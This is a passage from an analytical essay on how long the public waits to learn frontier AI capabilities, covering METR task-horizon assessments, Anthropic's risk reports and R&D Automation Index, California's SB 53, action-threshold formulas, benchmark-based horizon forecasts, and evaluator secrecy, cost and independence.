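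If an evaluator already in place had needed four weeks to reach METR's view of the July models, it would have known by 12 August, 85 days before the public did. But readers of METR's chart benefit only if embedded evaluators are allowed to publish what they find. Otherwise, the internal lead disappears only for a handful of people.

### What companies report, and who reads it

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August edition came out on the 14th and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It disclosed Model 2, a model stronger than Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic had finished training in July and had no plans to release. The public therefore learned of Model 2 within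 about six weeks of the end of its training.

Model 2's wait was short because of lucky timing. With a 30-day gap between cut-off and publication, a model that staff start using just before the cut-off becomes public knowledge after one month. If they start just after it, the wait is four to seven months, depending on when the next report appears. If first uses fall evenly between cut-offs, the average wait is 2.5 to 4 months. Companies typically release a model one to three months after first internal use, so many models will be public before a risk report mentions them. The reports help most with models that a company keeps internal for a long time.

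Governments may learn things that the public doesn't. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so they can help officials prepare but not correct public forecasts. The law also doesn't require developers to report a task horizon. METR's *Notes* lists a guide to SB 53 and three other sets of rules for frontier developers: the EU's Code of Practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027.

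| Information | Who sees it first | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic, which also gave METR a private version | 30 days after the cut-off |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR, and each company for its own part | 64 days after the assessment window |
| METR's two reviews of the August report | METR and Anthropic | 97 and 113 days after the cut-off |
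| Summaries under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | No public release required |
| Anthropic's automation figures for August | Anthropic | In September |

The figures in the last row come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's AI research work from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic suggests that other companies should regularly publish similar figures, but acknowledges that no standard method exists yet and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk.

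Such an index covers the models that staff actually use, so it avoids the internal lead, and a company can update it every month at little cost. But nobody has worked out how to turn it into a task horizon. It could also rise because a company reorganised its work to suit its agents, even if the agents hadn't improved.

Outsiders can sometimes get an early signal from a single published number. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. On 8 July, METR's Thomas Kwa used this figure in a METR note to argue that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone plausibly made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. METR published its assessment of the company 120 days later. Individual productivity can double without doubling the pace at which models improve, so Kwa's estimate was a reason to look more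 closely but couldn't replace the assessment.

### Acting before the dangerous level

If the lag can't be removed, a company or government can act at a lower horizon than the one it considers dangerous. The published horizon at which it should act is

action threshold = H* / (g × 2^(D/T))

where H* is the dangerous level, g the elicitation gap, T the doubling time and D the number of months that may pass between one test and a completed response to the next. Suppose that evaluators test the best internal model every three months, that getting a result and responding to it takes another month, and that g is 1.2, as in the middle case earlier. For a dangerous level of 160 hours, the thresholds are:

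| Doubling time | Growth in 4 months | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.49 times | 90 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2.16 times | 62 hours |
| 1.8 months | 4.67 times | 29 hours |

If evaluators can test only released models, they must add a two-month internal lead to D, which lowers the threshold at the recent pace from 62 hours to 42. Evaluators can also measure a 62-hour horizon with shorter, cheaper tasks than a 160-hour horizon would need.

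A margin is sufficient only if horizons grow no faster than the company assumed. If a company set its threshold at 62 hours and the doubling time then halved to 1.8 months, a model just below the threshold at one test could have a successor with a well-elicited horizon of about 345 hours before the company had finished responding. Testing more often would reduce this risk. With a wide margin, the company takes on costly safeguards, and perhaps delays products, months before the safeguards are needed.

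Anthropic's early-warning threshold is about the speed of research instead of a horizon. It appears to be the one that Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes from the company's July 2026 policy. It has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from more computing power or other inputs. By the time it gets there, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

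In August, Anthropic didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. In early November, the company wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra read METR's public report and concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed it already. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

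METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up, with a range of 1.3 to 3, is too uncertain to show whether the threshold is close or has already been passed. If the true factor can be 1.5 times the estimate, a company that wants to be ready before progress really doubles must act when the estimate reaches about 1.33. It will sometimes be responding to noise, because an equally plausible error in the other direction would mean that progress hadn't sped up at all. But if it waits for clear evidence of doubling, it will probably be late.

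Another way to leave a margin is to assess models that don't exist yet. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 considered the risk from near-future models as well as from GPT-5 itself. METR called this a big step forward but warned that the approach would need considerable work as models rapidly became more capable. Such an assessment can remain valid while a company builds and uses its next model, as long as progress stays within the range the assessment allowed for.

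The months after November 2025 show how wide that range has to be. According to its progress report, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release that month. Five days after that release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1. By 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, the best horizon would have been about 8 hours if horizons had doubled every seven months, or about 15 hours if they had doubled every 89 days. Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February, and METR put Mythos at 16 hours or more.

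The projection from the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of about two after only four and a half months. The faster trend came close, though the lower end of the interval for Mythos, 8.5 to 55 hours, is only slightly above the slow projection. Assessors of future models need to use the fastest plausible doubling time and also allow for a single model well above the resulting trend.

Planning exercises can assume a horizon instead of measuring one. In March 2026, METR researchers spent two hours acting as if they had AIs with horizons of about 200 hours, according to METR's notes. The best published horizon was then about 12 hours, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the exercise was set about 15 months ahead.

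### Estimating a horizon from other benchmarks

Benchmark scores usually come out with a model, weeks before METR publishes its horizon estimate. In February 2026, one forecaster used them to estimate horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster combined ten benchmarks of agentic work or difficult reasoning into an index like ECI, then fitted the relationship between index scores and METR horizons for eight models from 2025, giving more weight to the stronger ones.

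The fitted curve put Opus 4.6 far ahead, largely because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. The forecaster didn't trust this result, since developers choose which scores to publish, and moved the two final guesses closer together. A poll of the forecaster's followers provides a comparison:

| Model | Average guess in the poll | Forecaster's guess | METR's corrected horizon | Error of the forecaster's guess |
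|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours | About 12 hours | 1.7 months too low |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours | About 6.5 hours | 1.2 months too high |

The errors are expressed in months of progress, assuming that horizons double every 3.6 months. The forecaster did somewhat better than the poll and ranked the right model first. But the forecaster's two guesses are only 5% apart, while METR's horizons differ by a factor of 1.85.

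A simpler method would have done about as well for Opus. GPT-5.2, the previous leader, had a horizon of about 6 hours and came out 56 days earlier. Extending the trend from there, without any benchmark scores, gives 8.6 hours, almost exactly the forecaster's figure. The scores could have helped show whether Opus was above or below the trend. The original curve did put it above, and the forecaster had good reasons to discount that curve, but doing so made the guess worse in this case.

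The curve was also unstable. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, the added data changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks. In the new fit, GPT-5.3-Codex was rated slightly stronger than Opus 4.6, the opposite of what METR found.

METR published both horizons 15 days after release, so the forecast shortened the lag by two weeks at most. An estimate is more useful when METR takes longer, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro (77 days), or never measures the model. The curve is fitted to METR's published horizons, so it has the same elicitation gap. It also doesn't remove the internal lead, unless a company publishes scores for a model it hasn't released, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

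Another benchmark can't simply replace METR's scale. Horizons based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, doubled about every five months, much like METR's, but were almost four times as long. An observer who read a WeirdML horizon as a METR horizon would misplace the frontier by about seven months if horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

### Secrecy, cost and independence

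Anthropic's worry about helping rivals go faster is a good reason to keep training methods secret, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time to prepare. It is a weaker reason to keep a task horizon secret, because rivals can't learn from the number how a company achieved it. Despite the redactions, METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Publishing even a bare number can show that a company is ahead, which might push its competitors to hurry. An evaluator could avoid naming the leader by publishing only the longest horizon found across several companies' internal models. The Frontier Risk Report is a partial precedent. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and the companies could decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR states that,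 apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions.

Officials could also get access to unpublished evidence. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members should want to see METR's full report. That would let someone outside the company and METR check the evidence without revealing it to competitors. Forecasters would still have to trust METR's summary, and Rodriguez notes that METR itself considers this reliance on its judgement greater than ideal.

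Staff time limits how often anyone can repeat this work. METR's 78-day assessment at Anthropic occupied two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 person-weeks. Assessing four companies that thoroughly every quarter would take about 450 person-weeks a year, the work of about ten people and a third of METR's staff. The companies also have to contribute staff time. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR spent substantial time collecting data and doing analysis, according to thezvi's quotations from the report.

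According to its autumn 2025 progress report, METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main programmes in 2026, including risk assessment. That seems affordable for an industry that could lose a good deal of warning time without such work. Skilled evaluators may be harder to find than the money. It would be cheaper to run a small set of tests on every strong internal model and investigate in depth only those that show a large jump.

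Independence is a harder problem, because evaluators need the cooperation of the companies they judge. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies supply access and tokens, and a company that dislikes a review can refuse to cooperate with the next one. METR's record with Anthropic is reassuring. In May METR found Anthropic's case for very low risk inadequate, and in November the two disagreed about the early-warning threshold, yet Anthropic gave METR more access over the year.

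The terms of publication matter as much as the evaluator's honesty. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But readers can't tell how often a company uses a veto, because a vetoed review never appears. The terms for METR's November publications were better in this respect, since METR could at least disclose the existence of any redactions. Agreeing on a fixed publication date before testing starts would also stop a company from delaying a result it dislikes.
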